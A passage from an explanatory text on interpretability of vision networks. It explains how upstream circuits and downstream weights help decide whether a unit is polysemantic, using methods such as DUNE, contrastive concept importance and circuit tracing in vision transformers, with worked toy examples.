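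The regions may be impossible to recover from one layer's activations. A regular hexagon, for example, is both the sum of two triangles pointing in opposite directions and the sum of three line segments. The same set of activations could therefore come from two properties with three landmarks each or three properties with two landmarks each. Fel and colleagues proved that such decompositions are generally not unique. They suggest using the attention weights and each head's separate output, which show how the network built the sum.

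## What the circuit reveals, upstream and downstream

The weights around a unit contain evidence that its activations alone do not. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. From any unit, researchers can trace the circuit upstream to the earlier units that activate it, or downstream to the later units and class scores that use its output. If a unit responds to both dogs and violins, the upstream weights can show whether both activate it through the same earlier units, and the downstream weights can show whether later layers distinguish between them.

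### Two routes to the same activation

An earlier unit's contribution to a later one is its activation multiplied by the weight between them. Suppose that a unit has weights of 2, 1 and 3 from three earlier units, and that its constant is zero:

| Image | Activations of the earlier units | Contributions | Activation of the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (3, 0, 0) | (6, 0, 0) | 6 |
| Violin | (0, 0, 2) | (0, 0, 6) | 6 |

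The unit's activation is 6 in both cases, so it does not distinguish dogs from violins. The two vectors of contributions from earlier units are orthogonal, because no earlier unit contributes in both cases.

PURE (Dreyer et al., 2024) uses this difference. It collects the images that activate a unit most and clusters them by the circuits that produced the activation. The researcher has to choose the number of clusters in advance. PURE leaves the network unchanged, so the "pure" features it finds exist only as groups of images, and a researcher cannot switch one off directly.

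*DUNE* (2026) turns the clusters into working units. It processes each unit of a layer in four steps:

1. It collects the image patches (or positions, in a convolutional network) that activate the unit most. In the main experiments there were 400,000 patches per unit.
2. For each patch, it computes the list of contributions c = W_u ⊙ q. Here W_u is the list of the unit's weights, q is the list of activations in the previous layer, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. It then rescales each list to length 1, so that clustering depends on which earlier units contributed and not on how strongly.
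3. It clusters the lists with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense groups, determines their number from the data and can leave ambiguous patches out. A unit with only one cluster stays as it is.
4. It averages the lists in each cluster and uses the averages to divide the unit's weights among new subunits, one for each cluster.

The fourth step considers each earlier unit separately. A group of clusters S wins an earlier unit if

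ρ × (smallest entry within S) > largest entry outside S

where the entries are the sizes of that earlier unit's contributions in the cluster averages. The subunits in the smallest winning group share its weight equally. If no group wins, all the subunits share it. With entries of 0.8 and 0.3, the first cluster wins alone if ρ is 0.5, since 0.4 is more than 0.3, but not if ρ is 0.3. DUNE tries values of ρ from 0.05 to 1 and keeps the one for which each subunit responds most to its own cluster and least to the others.

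In the example, the dog subunit gets the whole weight from the first earlier unit, and the violin subunit gets the whole weight from the third. Neither wins the second, so they split its weight:

| | First weight | Second weight | Third weight | Dog image | Violin image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original unit | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Dog subunit | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Violin subunit | 0 | 0.5 | 3 | 0 | 6 |

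The subunits' weights add up to the original weights, so their outputs add up to the original output on every image, including images not used in the clustering. If the earlier activations are (1, 2, 1), the subunits output 3 and 4, and the original unit outputs 7.

This sum is exact only before a ReLU or another nonlinear step. If two subunits gave 5 and −2, their sum would be 3, but applying a ReLU to each one first would make the sum 5. DUNE therefore adds the subunits before the network continues. Unlike the latents of a sparse autoencoder, subunits can be negative, and most are at least slightly active on most images.

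### How coherent the subunits are

In the last layer of DINOv2, *DUNE* compared the subunits with the original units and with other decompositions, most of which had eight latents per original unit. It used three measures of whether each unit, latent or subunit had a single meaning. The coherence score is the similarity among each one's top 100 images, according to DINOv2's own activations. The prediction score is the correlation, over new images of all kinds, between each one's actual activation and the activation predicted from a single concept. For the third, three vision-language models compared the top nine images from two methods and voted for the more coherent set.

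| | Coherence (%) | Prediction (%) | Comparisons won | Classification accuracy | Variation reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 36.2 | 10.5 | 43% | 84.3% | 100% |
| Semi-NMF | 51.2 | 25.7 | 78% | 78.3% | 57% |
| Archetypal autoencoder | 51.6 | 33.0 | 56% | 81.3% | 85% |
| Matching Pursuit autoencoder | 56.9 | 31.8 | 57% | 82.9% | 90% |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 67% | 84.3% | 100% |

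Semi-NMF, which rewrites the activations as sums of directions with nonnegative coefficients, won the most comparisons but reduced accuracy by six percentage points. DUNE led the archetypal autoencoder by only about one point on the prediction score, but it lost no accuracy. Dividing the weights at random instead gave a coherence score of 35.7, about the same as for the original units, so the contributions matter, not just the larger number of units.

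The results were less consistent for other networks. In ConvNeXtV2, a convolutional network, DUNE's subunits had a prediction score of 18.5, barely above the original units' 18.2, while the Matching Pursuit autoencoder reached 33.0. In a larger version of DINOv2, all four autoencoders in the comparison had higher prediction scores than DUNE.

### Left-facing and right-facing dogs

PURE and DUNE both assume that if two concepts activate the same unit, they do so through different upstream circuits. Even if this is true, a unit with two different upstream circuits does not necessarily respond to two concepts, because both circuits may lead to the same one.

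Olah and colleagues traced the pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads in InceptionV1 over three layers, with matching units at each step, to the units that join them. They found this striking because the network could have used a simpler solution and responded to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout.

Suppose one of the final units has a weight of 2 from each of two detectors, one for left-facing dog heads and one for right-facing dog heads, and each detector outputs 3 for its own kind of head. The contributions are (6, 0) for a left-facing head and (0, 6) for a right-facing head, as far apart as those for the dog and the violin. DUNE would split the unit into two subunits, and the top images of each subunit would look more alike than those of the original unit. This would raise the coherence score even though the original unit had a single meaning, "dog head", so high scores for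 DUNE's subunits do not show that the original units were polysemantic.

The weights provide better evidence. In a convolutional network, a unit has a separate weight for each nearby position. Olah and colleagues found that the regions in which the two kinds of head excite the final units extend in different directions from the center, which allows the snouts to converge on the same point. Lining up the snouts makes sense if both belong to the same kind of object, but a network would have no reason to line up a dog with a violin in this way.

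Shared parts further upstream can also support a union, but they have to be fairly specific, because everything a vision model detects starts from edges and colors. The two dog-head pathways, for example, use corresponding parts, and Olah and colleagues noted that some of these parts also influence the later head detectors directly, bypassing both pathways.

The assumption can also fail because both PURE and DUNE usually examine only the layer immediately before the unit. If an earlier unit already mixes dogs with violins, both can reach the later unit through the same weight. With an activation of 3 and a weight of 2, the contributions are (6, 0, 0) for both dogs and violins, so DUNE would find one cluster and not split the unit. In InceptionV1, the car signal comes from a clean car detector just before it joins the dog units, so the method could separate cars from dogs there, but it might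 not be able to one layer later.

### Which scores depend on the unit

The simplest downstream test is ablation by class, in which a researcher switches a unit off, runs the network again on pictures from many classes, and records how much each class score changes. For a unit in the last hidden layer, the change follows directly from the weights. For example, switching off the water unit from the first section lowers the starfish and hippopotamus scores and raises the streetcar score. The effect of a unit in an earlier layer passes through other units first, so the researcher has to measure it.

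A table of such changes shows which classes depend on a unit, but the first section's hypothetical detector for starfish skin and hippopotamus mouths would produce the same table as the water unit. Comparing pictures with and without water can distinguish the two. If switching off the unit lowers the starfish score for starfish in an aquarium but not for starfish on a white plate, the score depends on the unit's response to water. Switching off a skin detector would lower the score in both pictures.

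*DUNE* used ablation to test whether its subunits have distinct effects. The researchers asked LLaVA-OneVision, a model that describes pictures, questions such as "Is there a cake in the image?" and identified the subunits that most favored "yes". They then switched these subunits off and asked for a description. In the strongest version of this test, 69% of descriptions omitted the target object, compared with 19% when the researchers switched off original units chosen in the same way. But the descriptions kept only 56% of the other objects, compared with 78% for the original units. The subunits are easier to target than the original units, although they also carry information about other objects.

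Concept relevance propagation, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2023, adds information about location. Ordinary relevance propagation starts from a class score, divides it among the units of the previous layer according to their contributions, and repeats this layer by layer down to the pixels. Concept relevance propagation follows only the part of the score that passes through a chosen unit. It can therefore show which parts of a picture contribute to the "streetcar" score through a window unit, and which contribute to the "fireboat" score through the same unit.

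Comparing a unit's maps for two classes can be useful only for units before the last hidden layer. In the last hidden layer of a network like InceptionV1, the class weight multiplies the unit's average activation, so the same weight applies at every position. Changing the class changes the strength or sign of the unit's map but not its shape. If ripples supply three-quarters of the water unit's activation, they supply three-quarters of its contribution to both "starfish" and "hippopotamus". A unit in an earlier layer can have differently shaped maps because its output reaches the two class scores through different later units. If a picture contains both a boat and a house, a window unit's map for "fireboat" might highlight only the boat's windows.

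### Evidence that two classes share

A feature can be important to a class without helping to distinguish it from another class. Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, measured this difference by explaining the gap between two class scores:

M = score_a − score_b

Class a is the target and class b is the alternative, or foil. The method describes a layer's activations as a sum of concept directions with nonnegative amounts. The contrastive importance of a concept is its amount in the picture multiplied by the average gradient of M as the amounts of all the concepts increase together from zero to their actual values.

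If only the final weighted sum separates the concepts from the scores, the gradient is constant. The importance of concept i, with amount u_i and direction d_i, is then the sum of two parts:

P_i = u_i (d_i · w_a) and Q_i = −u_i (d_i · w_b)

where w_a and w_b are the lists of weights for the two classes. P is the support for the target, and Q is positive when the concept lowers the foil's score. For the water unit with "starfish" as the target, the results are:

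| Foil | P | Q | P + Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hippopotamus | 1.6 | −1.0 | 0.6 |
| Streetcar | 1.6 | 1.2 | 2.8 |

Water is evidence for both the starfish and the hippopotamus, so most of its effect cancels when their scores are compared. It is evidence for the starfish and against the streetcar, so in that comparison the two effects add together. The starfish score alone would not show this difference, because it rises by 1.6 in both comparisons.

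Visser and colleagues applied the method to a ResNet-50, using ten concepts for each class. When they compared "beagle" with "English foxhound", which the network often confuses, several important concepts strongly raised both scores, so their effects partly canceled out. One concept from the beagle dictionary even favored the foxhound. When they compared "beagle" with "Rhodesian ridgeback", which the network confuses less often, more of the same concepts clearly favored the beagle.

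To check that these scores reflect the network's behavior, they removed the two highest-ranked concepts from the activations for 202 pairs of classes. This moved the gap between the two class scores in the predicted direction more than removing random concepts did. When the removed concepts favored the foil, the effect was also clearly larger than that of removing the concepts most important to the target class alone.

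Another experiment compared foils at increasing distances from the target in WordNet. Visser and colleagues again removed the top two concepts and calculated

specificity = change in M / (change in M + change in a broader contrast)

where the broader contrast might be dogs against all other classes, and both changes are absolute values. For the beagle and the foxhound, removing the concepts also changed the evidence for "dog", which lowered the specificity. Specificity tended to rise as the foil became more distant, for target classes from many parts of the hierarchy. Concepts that separate distant classes therefore tend to affect the chosen pair more than the broader contrast.

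Contrastive importance could help find reuse across distant classes. In a picture of a diver, a concept for round metal should raise both "scuba diver" and "steam locomotive", giving a positive P and a negative Q. However, each target's dictionary contains only concepts found in that class, so a result for the diver would not show that pictures of locomotives activate the same concept. Visser and colleagues suggest using shared dictionaries, such as those from sparse autoencoders, in future work. Even with a shared dictionary, a negative Q would show that the concept supports both classes but not whether it has one meaning.

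### Treated alike or canceled

Downstream weights provide better evidence about meaning when a researcher compares what later units do with each case. In the toy model of dogs, cars and mushrooms, the second unit gives 0.5 for both a dog and a car. The dog reading combines this unit with the first one:

| Picture | Contribution of first unit | Contribution of second unit | Dog reading after the ReLU |
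|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Car | −0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |

The second unit contributes the same amount in both rows. The first unit cancels that contribution for the car, leaving only the dog's. If later layers routinely do this, they are separating two features that happen to share a unit, which supports packing.

A union unit should need no such correction. A later beagle detector can use the dog-head unit whichever way the dog is facing, and canceling left-facing heads would make the detector worse. If later units respond to both cases in the same way, and no other units cancel either one, this is evidence that the unit is a union.

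This inference from how the two kinds of unit work can be wrong, because other evidence can also cancel one of the cases of a shared-property unit. In the invented fireboat example, windows support "streetcar" but water counts against it, so a boat's windows do little for the streetcar score. Windows mean the same thing on a boat and on a streetcar, but the class also depends on other evidence. A researcher should therefore examine many later units. If some of them use boat windows and streetcar windows in the same way, the earlier unit probably has a common meaning, even if other later units cancel one of the two.

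Equal treatment of dogs and cars by later units can also mislead. A later unit may itself be polysemantic and pass on the mixture without separating it. A network might never correct a mixture that causes few errors in training. Cancellation may be hard to see because a network can spread it over dozens of small weights, or use a constant and a ReLU to remove a weak unwanted signal. The test is most convincing when the researcher knows which units do the canceling and can switch them off. If a dog detector then starts responding to cars, those units were suppressing its response to them.

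### Circuits in vision transformers

Tracing whole circuits by hand takes a long time, and transformers are harder to trace than convolutional networks because attention moves information between patches. Kim, Kim and colleagues automated much of the work in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025). They trained sparse autoencoders on layers throughout three vision transformers (CLIP, DINOv2, and one trained on labels) and described 200 latents per layer by hand, or 6,600 in total. One latent in the label-trained transformer responded to the foreheads of various animals, despite large differences in appearance, which suggests that it represents a part many classes share.

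To find a circuit for a picture, the method first selects the latents in the last layer that contribute most to the class score. It then works backward, selecting the latents in each layer that have the most influence on those already chosen. The influence of latent u on a later latent d is approximately

I = (∂m/∂d) × (∂d/∂u) × (u − u₀)

where m is the class score minus the average of all the class scores, and u₀ is the median activation of u. If d raises m by 0.5 per unit of activation, u raises d by 2 per unit, and u is 3 above its median, the influence is 3.

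Kim and colleagues tested the circuits on 1,500 ImageNet pictures. Faithfulness is the share of m that remains when only the circuit is active, measured from the level without any circuit and averaged over circuits of different sizes:

| Circuit | Label-trained transformer | CLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected latents | 94% | 82% | 85% |
| Selected units | 61% | 32% | 43% |
| Random latents | 30% | 27% | 28% |

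The circuits of selected latents therefore account for most of the class score in these pictures. In a circuit for a Granny Smith apple, the early layers detected the color green, layer 6 detected round shapes, layer 8 detected round fruit, and layer 9 had a latent for Granny Smith apples. In a circuit for a freight car, latents for graffiti, a container and wheels fed into a latent for freight cars. These circuits look compositional, but showing reuse would require finding the same latents in circuits for other classes, such as the wheel latent in a circuit for a tractor.

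Kim and colleagues switched off the graffiti latent and similar misleading latents for other classes, then measured how well the network's score separated pictures of the real object from pictures containing only the misleading feature. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the result rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%. The latents therefore supported the wrong answers. Other classes may still use them, because accuracy would also fall by about 0.1 percentage points if one class in 1,000 lost all its correct answers.

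Pictures of the same class shared more of their 100 most important latents in later layers, while the overlap between classes stayed low throughout. Low overlap is still compatible with some reuse, since even five shared latents out of 100 could include the wheel or forehead latent. Subtracting the average class score also gives no credit to a latent that raises every class equally, so the circuits probably leave out some of the most widely shared features.

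The same method can trace the causes of a single latent if m is that latent's activation instead of a class score. This can avoid the one-layer limit of PURE and DUNE. A researcher could trace a latent or unit once for pictures of dogs and once for pictures of violins to find the layer where the two circuits first meet.

### A latent for "three"

Upstream tracing can also reveal a shared property that is not visible in a latent's most active patches. Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, trained autoencoders on each layer of a CLIP transformer. The patches that most activated one latent in layer 22 seemed to have little in common. The researchers used relevance propagation to trace each activation back to the parts of the picture that caused it. In one picture these were three round objects, in another two dogs and a person, and in a third the digit 3 on a ball.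 They concluded that the latent represents "three".

To test the tracing, the researchers added patches to a blank picture in order of traced importance. The latents generally recovered their activation faster than when the researchers added the most active patches first. This is good evidence that tracing finds the causes of an activation more reliably than a map of where the latent is active does.

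The interpretation of this latent is less certain. Many pictures contain three of something, so a person looking at a few highlighted regions could see a pattern of threes by chance. Pictures with two, three and four copies of the same object would be a better test. If the interpretation is right, the latent combines groups of three objects with the digit 3, which are related only in meaning, much like "$$$" and a piggy bank.

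Kim, Han and Kwak also propose a graph of such concepts, in which each node is a concept direction in one layer and each edge measures how much one concept contributes to another in a later layer. The same node can appear in the graphs for a bus and a house because the directions come from pictures of all classes and the edges do not depend on a class score. Concept relevance propagation, by contrast, has to start from a score.

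A node with two sources and two destinations may not have a single meaning. In a graph for dog pictures, the route through the node might lead only to dog classes, while in a graph for violin pictures it leads only to musical instruments. The node would then carry two separate signals. A shared property would be more likely if the routes from bus windows and house windows both led to the same later concept, such as "glass".

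### Seven arguments for a curve detector

Olah and colleagues made an unusually complete case for a group of units in an early layer of InceptionV1. They argued that each one detects curves with a radius of about 60 pixels in a particular orientation. None of their seven arguments is specific to curves, and the same kinds of evidence could show that a unit shared by divers and locomotives detects rounded metal:

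| Argument | Evidence for a curve detector | Evidence that would support a rounded-metal detector |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | Synthesized images contain curves | Synthesized images show polished, rounded metal without whole tanks or engines |
| Dataset examples | Strong responses to good curves, weaker ones to imperfect curves | Responses weaken gradually as metal becomes duller or flatter |
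| Synthetic examples | Responses to drawn curves, but not to straight lines or sharp corners | Responses to plain metal cylinders, but not to wooden ones |
| Joint tuning | As a curve rotates, the detector for the next orientation takes over | As the surface changes, detectors for other surfaces take over |
| Implementation | The weights assemble a curve from shorter ones | Tanks and engines reach the unit through the same detectors for highlights and edges |
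| Use | Later units for circles and spirals use the curves | Later units for other metal objects use the signal |
| Handwritten circuit | Weights set by hand largely reproduce the behavior | A metal detector built by hand responds to both classes as the original does |

The implementation argument is most detailed for curves. Each curve detector has positive weights from earlier detectors for curves in a similar orientation, arranged along the shape of its curve. At every point of the curve, it has negative weights from detectors for the opposite orientation. The transformer circuits of 2025 show a similar progression from color contrasts to lines to curves, so the curve circuit is less likely to be peculiar to one network.

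Olah and colleagues acknowledged that the seven arguments do not rule out a rare second case that also activates a curve detector. They saw no sign of one in the weights, but they did not understand the role of many small weights. This gap matters more for a unit suspected of being polysemantic, since the researcher is looking for a rare second case.

There is much less evidence for the diver and the locomotive. Carter and colleagues produced synthesized images and estimates of how much the pattern supports each class, which cover the first argument and part of the sixth. Synthetic examples take more work for high-level features. Olah and colleagues suggested using a three-dimensional model to produce dog heads from different angles, and a similar model could produce metal cylinders. They found that arguments from circuits remain fairly easy to apply to high-level features.

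A researcher could also compare the two explanations directly by handwriting a replacement circuit for each. One would detect rounded metal, and the other would add the outputs of an air-tank detector and a locomotive detector. Both might reproduce the original unit's responses to divers and locomotives, but only the first should also respond to a kettle. The better explanation would be the one whose circuit better predicted the original unit's responses to new objects and the effects of those responses on later layers.
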